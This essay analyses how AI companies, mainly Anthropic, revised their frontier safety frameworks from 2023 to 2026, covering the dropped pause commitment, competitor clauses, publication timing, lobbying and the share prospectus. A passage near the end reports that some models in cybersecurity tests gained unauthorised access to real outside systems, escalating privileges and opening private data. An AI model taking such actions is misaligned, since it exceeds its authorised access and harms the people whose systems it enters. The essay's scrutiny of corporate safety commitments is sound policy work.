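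This explanation doesn't account for the low governance scores. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could appoint both without a breakthrough in machine learning. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry has an innovation problem in analysing risk and an adoption problem in governance, where good practices exist but few companies have written them into their frameworks. Some companies may follow these practices without including them. Microsoft and Amazon are large, established corporations, yet they scored only 25% and 21% on governance. These scores may reflect what the companies chose to put in the documents more than how they are run.

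Anthropic's policy has a similar divide, for a different reason. Its commitments on disclosure are firm. The company will give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, tell the public whenever it has redacted something, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to meeting the safety standard it recommends for the whole industry. It cites competition, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

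That could be an honest account of a real constraint, but a company might also write it to get credit for high standards without having to meet them alone. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow, though it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for flexibility about which safeguard to use, but a much weaker reason for refusing to tell outsiders when a plan has changed. Anthropic promises that it will either match its practices to the safeguards described in its risk reports or track and report noteworthy departures. A company can keep that promise however the science turns out. When a framework is loose about safeguards and also doesn't commit to disclosing changes, uncertainty explains only the looseness about safeguards.

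### What the text leaves open

A close reading can show what a company promised, who gets to interpret the promise, and what would count as breaking it, but the company's intent is harder to determine. Two companies could adopt Microsoft's sentence word for word, one because it planned to pause and the other because its lawyers saw that "sufficiently" would give it wide discretion.

The text also doesn't show what happens inside the company, and it can mislead in either direction. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but its 2025 framework contained no firm commitment to such testing. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for the earlier work because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. They warn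 that their method may underrate companies that do more than they write and overrate those that do less. They also score whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

Wording also affects how much a good compliance record shows about a company's intentions. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down, and nothing it does could breach that clause. An auditor who found no breaches of a framework full of such clauses would learn very little. If the framework set firm triggers and dates, the same finding would be evidence that the company meant what it wrote.

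## Evidence from revisions: what was removed, added and softened

Deleting a firm clause is easier to interpret than wording that was loose from the start, because the company has already shown it could write the stricter version. Anthropic provides the most material to study, having published nine versions of its policy since September 2023.

### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. It allowed one narrow exception, which did not cover ordinary commercial competition. GovAI notes that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

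In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary rivals. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the same capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This competitor clause is in a footnote, and it isn't among the eleven notable changes that Anthropic's change log lists for version 2.0, as reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The entry describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who relied on the log would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

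Two smaller revisions in 2025 kept the promise and the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

A footnote had made Anthropic's old promise depend on rivals too, so the revision was partly a change of default. Under the old policy, according to GovAI, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

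At the same time, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers, along with a passage on cyberattacks, without explaining why in the new policy. Cyberattacks had been a capability under assessment, never a formal category, but the omission looks odd now. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking.

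Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, without restoring the duty to pause. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which the company says was also true of version 3.0. Later that month it gave its outside trustees the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it added the duty to disclose every redaction, but stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance.

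### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic replaced the commitment with recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Most of these give outsiders more information, and very little in them would stop a release.

The outside review comes closest to an independent check, and its terms are good. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties there. They see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, have 30 days to comment publicly, and may publish criticisms of the company's conduct. But the policy requires a full review only when a report on a "highly capable" model is significantly redacted or when the trustees ask for one.

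The compulsory review starts when a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

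Anthropic began trying out external reviews before any model had triggered the requirement for them, and METR has already reviewed parts of the company's August risk report.

In the roadmap, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It has also added goals, including a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it planned in October with a target date of 15 January 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

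Anthropic has also made a new promise that if a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI welcomed this but thought the company could have promised more that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's safety goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

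### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is also married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so his family has a large stake in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he published on the day of the release, he gives his own views rather than the company's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

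1. The policies could serve their main purposes, such as making companies hurry to build safeguards, without an unbreakable promise.
2. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". Karnofsky thought that a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but he never counted on it.
3. Anthropic could always revise the text. METR's original proposal also suggested a clause for companies whose rivals refused to slow down. Karnofsky saw the first policy as a draft, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable.
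4. A rigid promise is useful only if its authors foresee the future well. Otherwise it takes safety staff away from more important work, tempts people to satisfy the letter of the rule, and turns colleagues against safety work in general.
5. The next levels of safeguards would have had to withstand attackers backed by a state. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect was similar.
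6. Pausing alone would probably do no good. There is a wide grey zone in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous either. A company that paused then would seem to be crying wolf.
7. The old thresholds put pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic entered the grey zone in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer argue that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic's explanation is that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

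An earlier paper by Karnofsky supports his account of his own intentions fairly well. He wrote that companies making if-then commitments would delay a model "if needed", which sounds like a pause, but he also proposed that they might stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building something more capable.

But one designer's hopes don't settle what the company promised. METR's suggested clause was broader than the exception Anthropic adopted in 2023, but it required a company using it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have copied that clause but published a firmer commitment, so readers who took the pause seriously weren't misreading the document.

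Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that any change is bad. That is a sensible way to treat a technical standard, but people value a promise partly because they expect it to be kept even when it becomes inconvenient.

If pressure tempted staff to misread test results, the policy was affecting real decisions, which counts against the idea that it was only for show. But Anthropic could have relieved that pressure and kept the pause by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would presumably answer that a lone pause is a bad idea whoever makes that decision. His defence therefore depends mostly on the sixth step, and someone who thinks a leading company's pause would alarm governments into acting has little reason to accept the rest.

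### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and he writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that the company's employees gave him that impression more than a dozen times. He had been asking them about a supposed promise not to push forward the state of the art. Many denied that the company had made that promise, but in almost every conversation, he says, they told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Their only caveat, if they gave one, was that the company would revise the policy as it learned what worked. Habryka doesn't accuse Karnofsky of giving him this impression, and found his statements consistent over time.

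This is one man's memory of private conversations, but it fits both Karnofsky's concession and GovAI's account. GovAI says that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The employees may well have believed what they told Habryka. If so, outsiders could have been misled without anyone lying, because staff were describing a promise that the company's leaders felt free to withdraw.

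Critics in 2023 found it unclear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, who works there, answered by pointing to the conditions in the company's policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he explained that he had been talking about what the text contained, not about whether it might change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation. He now thinks that is extremely unlikely, so the new version relies on transparency instead.

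Habryka answered that a pause depended most on whether Anthropic's leaders would still think it was a good idea when the time came, a condition that had never been in the text. If they didn't, he said, they would change the policy. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. That goes a little too far, since rewriting a commitment has consequences for the company, as the reaction to version 3.0 showed. But Hubinger's explanation doesn't really answer the complaint, because people who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do.

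In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He argues that people had relied on the old promise, so withdrawing it harms them even if the new policy is better. Other critics said people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky agreed there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few people could say who had promised what to whom, or which plans they had based on it.

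Habryka recalls that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between campaigning for an immediate slowdown and building the tests and commitments that would justify one later. He guesses that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into the second approach, though others in the discussion thought this was an overestimate. Even if the true figure is half that, many people spent years on a strategy that relied heavily on company commitments.

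Eliezer Yudkowsky claims to have predicted the retreat, and GovAI had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. Hermle and Leicht had predicted that companies would discard inconvenient policies. These predictions came true, but that does not show whether Anthropic had been sincere.

GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but its view shifted as it studied the policy. It compared three things Anthropic could have done: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote, or drop it and explain why. Using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk, even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third option. In making this comparison, GovAI assumed that falling behind would be worse for safety, which Anthropic's critics dispute.

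### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these rules with the present High and Critical thresholds. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger, leaving that risk to other policies, and added its own competitor clause.

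OpenAI's clause is more demanding than the one Anthropic had then, but the timing looks worse, because OpenAI introduced it about two months before its models neared the High level in biology. However, OpenAI has not announced using it.

Google DeepMind introduced industry-wide recommendations a year before Anthropic. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take additional precautions. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025 it also extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

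Meta firmly promised in 2025 to stop development at its strictest threshold, so it had a stronger commitment to retreat from than companies that had only ever written "may".

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, compiled these changes in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents, research, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed.

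Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, one of the three companies that failed, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which may well have affected the grades. This matters less for the finding about pausing, since anyone can compare two versions of a policy. A bigger problem is that "weakened or eliminated" covers very different edits. Anthropic deleted a promise, while OpenAI kept most of its promise and added an exception. Anthropic's deletion was the most conspicuous, yet it still got the top grade, so the ranking doesn't show which company weakened its commitments most.

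### Changes of tone

Some revisions change how a company describes its policy without changing a rule. In 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the July 2026 version, it describes a voluntary framework for making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is a different standard, under which a company that believes its models will cure diseases can accept a good deal of risk. Anthropic itself estimates both the benefits and the costs.

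In parts of its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic sounds regretful and blames slow governments, a political climate hostile to regulation, and tests that proved ambiguous. Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote that he was "affirmatively excited" about the changes, though he expected many readers to accept them sadly. He complained that people had turned the old policy into a "sacred cow".

By November the company's chief executive had taken a more worried tone than the policy's. In an essay, Amodei described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wanted the industry to slow down enough to get through it safely. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

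One can believe both, since slowing down is not stopping. But Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment was that others would not pause, and a leading company that calls pausing undesirable makes them less likely to do so. One critic of the rewrite argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon something good for human survival, the company should have been screaming for help. GovAI complained more mildly in March that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei's November proposals, which include speed limits on AI that improves itself, partly address that complaint.

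### Telling learning from retreat

A company will say that experience changed its mind whether it has learned something or is giving in to pressure. Whether the reason was new, whether the company disclosed the change, how soon the old rule would have applied, and what the company added in return can help distinguish the two.

Anthropic had two main reasons for version 3.0. It had learned that capability tests are harder to interpret than it expected in 2023, as the inconclusive trial showed. It was also worried about competition, but that concern was older. METR had discussed careful companies falling behind careless ones when it first proposed the policies, and Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent realisation. The difficulty of interpreting tests is a good argument for rewriting the trigger, perhaps by pausing whenever the company can't show that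 a model is safe. It does not explain removing the pause, which Anthropic could justify only with the older argument about competition.

Anthropic discloses its revisions better than most companies. It keeps old versions online, usually with the edits marked, and its log for July 2026 records that fewer employees will see the unredacted reports. The large exception is the competitor clause of 2024, which Anthropic left out of the log.

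The table sets out how close several of Anthropic's rules were to applying when it loosened or removed them.

| Change | How close the old rule was | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full testing every six months instead of three | The latest round had been three days late | Rushed tests were worse tests |
| October 2024: no fixed sixfold margin between tested models and dangerous ones | Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin | The science couldn't support a precise figure |
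| March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Anthropic activated the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, two months later | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop skilled insiders | Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the likeliest danger |
| February 2026: no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said this was getting hard to rule out | Preset capability levels had proved ambiguous |
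| February 2026: no commitment to pause | Leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years | A lone pause would leave the least careful developers setting the pace |

The changes of October 2024 look like the result of learning from experience. Anthropic volunteered that it had missed a deadline by three days, which seems too minor a lapse to be a pretext for weakening its policy. Still, it responded to most of the shortfalls it found that year by changing the rule. The one exception was a case where its tests had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and there it mainly promised to change its practice.

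The edit of May 2025 is the most suspicious in the table, though it got much less attention than the pause. Anthropic's reason is plausible. At that level, the company was mostly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and jailbreaking the public version is a more likely route to that than theft. But the company could have made this argument at any time in the previous seven months, and it did so only when the standard was about to apply. Karnofsky recalls that people inside the company disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the models, and he thinks meeting it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Loosening a rule in the month it falls due, because the company couldn't have met a strict reading of it, is a strong sign of weak commitment.

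The threshold for automating a junior researcher's work is a milder case. Anthropic gave up a duty to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing aims of their own, which would have applied once a model crossed the threshold. It was already largely fulfilling this duty by publishing reports on that risk for its newest models without waiting for the threshold, and the new risk reports continue that reporting.

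Anthropic removed the pause commitment earlier than it had to, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. This counts somewhat in its favour, since a cynical company might have kept the good publicity for another year and used the footnote at the last moment. But a promise about the most dangerous models anyone will have built lasted only two years, and by then the company was fairly sure it would not want to keep it.

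The four companies' revisions to their rules on pausing mostly gave them more freedom to continue, which learning alone doesn't explain. If the companies had only discovered that their tests were unreliable, we would expect some of them to pause on weaker evidence, since an unreliable test can miss a danger as easily as it can exaggerate one. Anthropic did take precautions in 2025 when it was unsure about biological weapons, but competition explains the overall pattern much better, whatever the people writing the policies believed.

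It remains a question whether Anthropic added anything as costly as what it removed. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed version 3 among the company's failings. Mowshowitz relates that Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility and replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the list. Several of the decisions were expensive. The November delay may have been expensive too, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news.

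These decisions don't replace the rule Anthropic deleted, though. Decisions that require sacrifice are good evidence about the people now in charge, but they don't oblige anyone to decide the same way next time. Mowshowitz thinks the new policy depends on trusting the company, since it can change the policy whenever it likes.

The best candidate for a replacement of similar weight is the permanent access to the company that Anthropic gave outside evaluators in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic didn't wait for competitors to do the same, and outsiders working inside the company could notice it quietly backing away from its commitments even if no published document showed this. But Anthropic hasn't written this access into its policy, which was still the July version in early December. Amodei says he hopes to formalise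 the company's voluntary steps over time. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy and the company must publish the new text, but the policy requires neither step if Anthropic ends the evaluators' access.

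## Evidence from timing and from what different audiences are told

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company until that Friday to accept his terms for using its models. The shared date is weak evidence that the two are connected, because AI companies publish several safety documents a year and nearly all of them come out close to a launch, a hearing or a funding round.

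Suppose twelve important events fall on random days of the year. A document published on a random day has about a 63% chance of landing within two weeks of at least one of them, and a 21% chance of landing within three days. One coincidence is therefore weak evidence of a motive. Several dates together can be stronger evidence if one explanation predicts them better than the others.

### Deadlines, launches and decisions

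When a government sets a deadline, we expect several companies to publish within days of each other, around a date they have known for months, whether or not they have a model to release. When a launch triggers a requirement to publish, we expect one company to publish alone shortly before its release, with changes that concern abilities the new model has or nearly has. Delaying the launch would also delay the document. A company that wants to influence a decision would publish voluntarily before the decision is made, and write for the people making it.

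| Date | Publication or pledge | Nearby events | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make safety pledges at the White House | Washington is considering rules for AI | Influence |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first RSP | More companies join the White House pledges a week earlier; Amazon announces a large investment in Anthropic six days later; the Bletchley summit is six weeks away | Influence, or keeping an earlier promise |
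| Late October 2023 | Several companies publish safety policies | The British government has asked for them before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November | Deadline |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's board fired and reinstated its chief executive a month earlier | Influence, or follow-up to Bletchley |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul summit opens four days later | Deadline or influence |
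| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks | The Seoul summit | Influence |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP version 2.0 | Anthropic releases an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later | Launch, or chance |
| 3–10 February 2025 | First frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a draft from xAI, a revision from Google DeepMind | The Paris summit opens on 10 February | Deadline |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework | OpenAI releases the models o3 and o4-mini the next day; it announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier | Launch or influence |
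| 14 May 2025 | RSP version 2.2 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 eight days later | Launch |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP version 3.0 | The Pentagon's ultimatum; a $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier | Influence, or chance |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP version 3.1 | Five weeks of criticism of version 3.0 | Influence |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law | An executive order, a draft bill and meetings in Congress | Influence |
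| Late September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Joint Commitment | Congress cannot agree on a law | Influence |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic's share prospectus | Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public | Legal requirement |
| 9 November 2026 | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | Anthropic published its prospectus two weeks earlier | Influence |

The clearest case of a deadline affecting publication is February 2025. At the Seoul summit, the companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the last eight days, with no common launch to explain the timing. They probably wouldn't have published then if nobody had asked. This is only weak evidence about whether they meant what they wrote, since sincere people also wait until deadlines.

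The two revisions of spring 2025 seem more closely tied to product launches. Anthropic loosened its rule on protecting models from insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter standard. The change is awkward for the company, but it is also some evidence that people there paid attention to the policy, because a company that ignored its framework would have no need to change it before a launch.

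OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 is the plainest attempt to influence a decision. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it appeared a day after a White House executive order, alongside a bipartisan draft bill, and in the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI used the blueprint to tell Congress how to govern the most capable AI systems, so its purpose was clear. The purpose of a safety framework published at such a moment is harder to judge, because the company presents it as directing its own conduct.

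The timing of Anthropic's first policy fits several explanations, and the dates can't show which of them mattered. Anthropic dates the policy to 19 September 2023, a week after the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Anthropic had joined the original pledges in July, when The Verge quoted its promise to share plans on "responsible scaling" in "the coming weeks", and the policy followed about two months later. Publishing early is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic had already told the White House and the press to expect a policy. The policy was also ready in time for the Bletchley summit and the announcement of Amazon's investment.

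### The Pentagon dispute and the share offering

Version 3.0 was probably not an attempt to placate the government, although its timing makes it look like one. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The pause commitment covered neither, so removing it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Anthropic still refused the terms, and before the month was over President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

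Anthropic announced the change prominently, and Karnofsky published a long defence of it on the same day. This makes it less likely that the company hoped a bigger story would distract attention from an unpopular change, though the dates alone don't rule that out.

Critics also connect the retreat to money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that after the retreat Anthropic raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building, "in that order". The order is suggestive, but a fast-growing AI company has almost always just raised money or is about to. To show that investors caused the retreat, a critic would have to find that Anthropic weakened its commitments near funding rounds more often than it strengthened them.

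The share offering doesn't show this so far. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, and it published the first public version on 26 October. Between those dates it cut the number of employees who see its unredacted risk reports, which weakened oversight, but it also gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, which strengthened oversight more. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons both to look safe and to avoid constraints, so the offering could explain either change.

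### Pledges made to governments

At a meeting in August 2026, the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of the companies' models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the framework, and in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote to Trump asking for its release. An unpublished agreement can't do much to impress recruits or customers, although it can still please the government.

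The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which followed in late September, was very public. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with Trump. Its four points cover internal controls on models, giving oversight staff enough power, independent audits, and review by an independent committee of the board. Nobody announced a way to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

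Supporters and critics of the Joint Commitment agree on much of this. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation. A critic would object to it for the same reason. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was only a start, but it came with no date for the next step, which makes his claim harder to believe.

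The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security committed its signers to little more. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House document six weeks earlier, did not sign in Paris. Neither pledge would have required much of them, so their decision to sign only one probably had more to do with who was asking than with how they treat dangerous models. Since the American government hadn't signed either, not signing may have seemed safer.

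### The argument that safety work deflects regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) offer a theory that would explain many of these dates. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between a company using technology to avoid an existing law, as file-sharing services did with copyright, and a company trying to change what the law will be. They put privacy techniques such as encryption in the first category, and argue that tests for dangerous capabilities, and the if-then commitments built on them, can serve the second purpose.

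They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a wildfire. A company regulates itself in a way it can tolerate, so legislation seems less necessary by the time lawmakers consider it.

According to this argument, companies treat their tests as good enough to justify relying on voluntary policies but too immature to put into law. In their frameworks, they describe the tests as rigorous. Anthropic says its tests provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI describes its own as "science-backed". But when governments propose rules, the companies emphasise that the science is young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for comment, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

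The companies propose more research as the remedy, and they pay for some of it. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help finance a fund that gives grants to independent researchers working on evaluations, and Meta has its own grants for universities. Yew and Judge think this research lends authority to the voluntary policies and helps prevent binding rules. They compare the funding to the payments that credit rating agencies took from the banks whose bonds they rated.

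Yew and Judge examine how the techniques affect regulation, whatever anyone intended. They say they are not claiming that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. A company could mean everything in its framework and still affect regulation in the way they describe.

The companies' two statements about testing also don't have to conflict. A company can reasonably take precautions on inconclusive evidence, as Anthropic did over biological weapons in 2025, and still worry about a law that locks in today's tests. But immature tests are also a reason for lawmakers to demand wider safety margins. Companies that mention the uncertainty only when arguing for lighter rules are being selective, and Yew and Judge are right to notice this.

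### Testing the argument on particular laws

If companies publish frameworks mainly to keep regulation away, we would expect them to oppose laws that make the frameworks legally binding. Anthropic's record is mixed. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but publicly opposed SB 1047, a stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. "Opposed" oversimplifies its position on SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This was not an endorsement, but we would not expect it from a company that only wanted to stop the bill.

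OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and its 2026 blueprint is consistent with that position. The position is also convenient, since Congress rarely passes anything about AI. Its sincerity would be easier to judge if OpenAI backed a particular federal bill that required the company to do more than it already does.

Yew and Judge could answer that supporting a mild law is another way of shaping regulation. SB 53 requires companies to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic had already published, so Anthropic had little to lose by endorsing it, and its competitors would have had to do the same work. That may be true, but if opposing a law counts as deflecting regulation and supporting one counts as shaping it, the theory fits whatever a company does. A fair test needs a law that would require more of the company than its own framework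 does.

Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic has been quietly promoting a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release if there was an imminent risk of its killing more than 50 people. Anthropic's own policy gives no outsider that power. The threshold is high, and an imminent risk would be hard to prove before release, but the bill is a proposal for binding rules, not a substitute for them. Lansing still thinks the company is determined to keep regulation in its own hands. The bill is consistent with that suspicion too, because whoever writes the first draft usually gets to choose the threshold.

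The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Yew and Judge's claim. Companies use their frameworks to influence what the law will require, and they generally prefer laws close to what they already do. The stronger claim, that the frameworks exist to prevent binding law, fits the Joint Commitment better than Anthropic's lobbying. Even with the Joint Commitment, it was Trump who opposed legislation, and some of the signers might have accepted it.

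### What Anthropic told investors

A company that publishes safety documents for show might tell investors something different, especially in a document where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, makes it possible for the first time to compare the two accounts.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. In most public statements a company gains by sounding safe, but in a risk section it gains by warning about everything, because investors find it hard to sue over a danger they were warned about. The section's length alone therefore isn't evidence of candour. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,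 complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors.

Specific admissions are better evidence than general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

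On several important points, investors read much the same thing as everyone else. Anthropic's S-1 filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that the regulation Anthropic is campaigning for would also apply to the company and could slow its growth. It adds that regulators have used the company's disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less open competitors receive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but won't slow down unless the whole industry does, which matches both the current policy and Amodei's essays.

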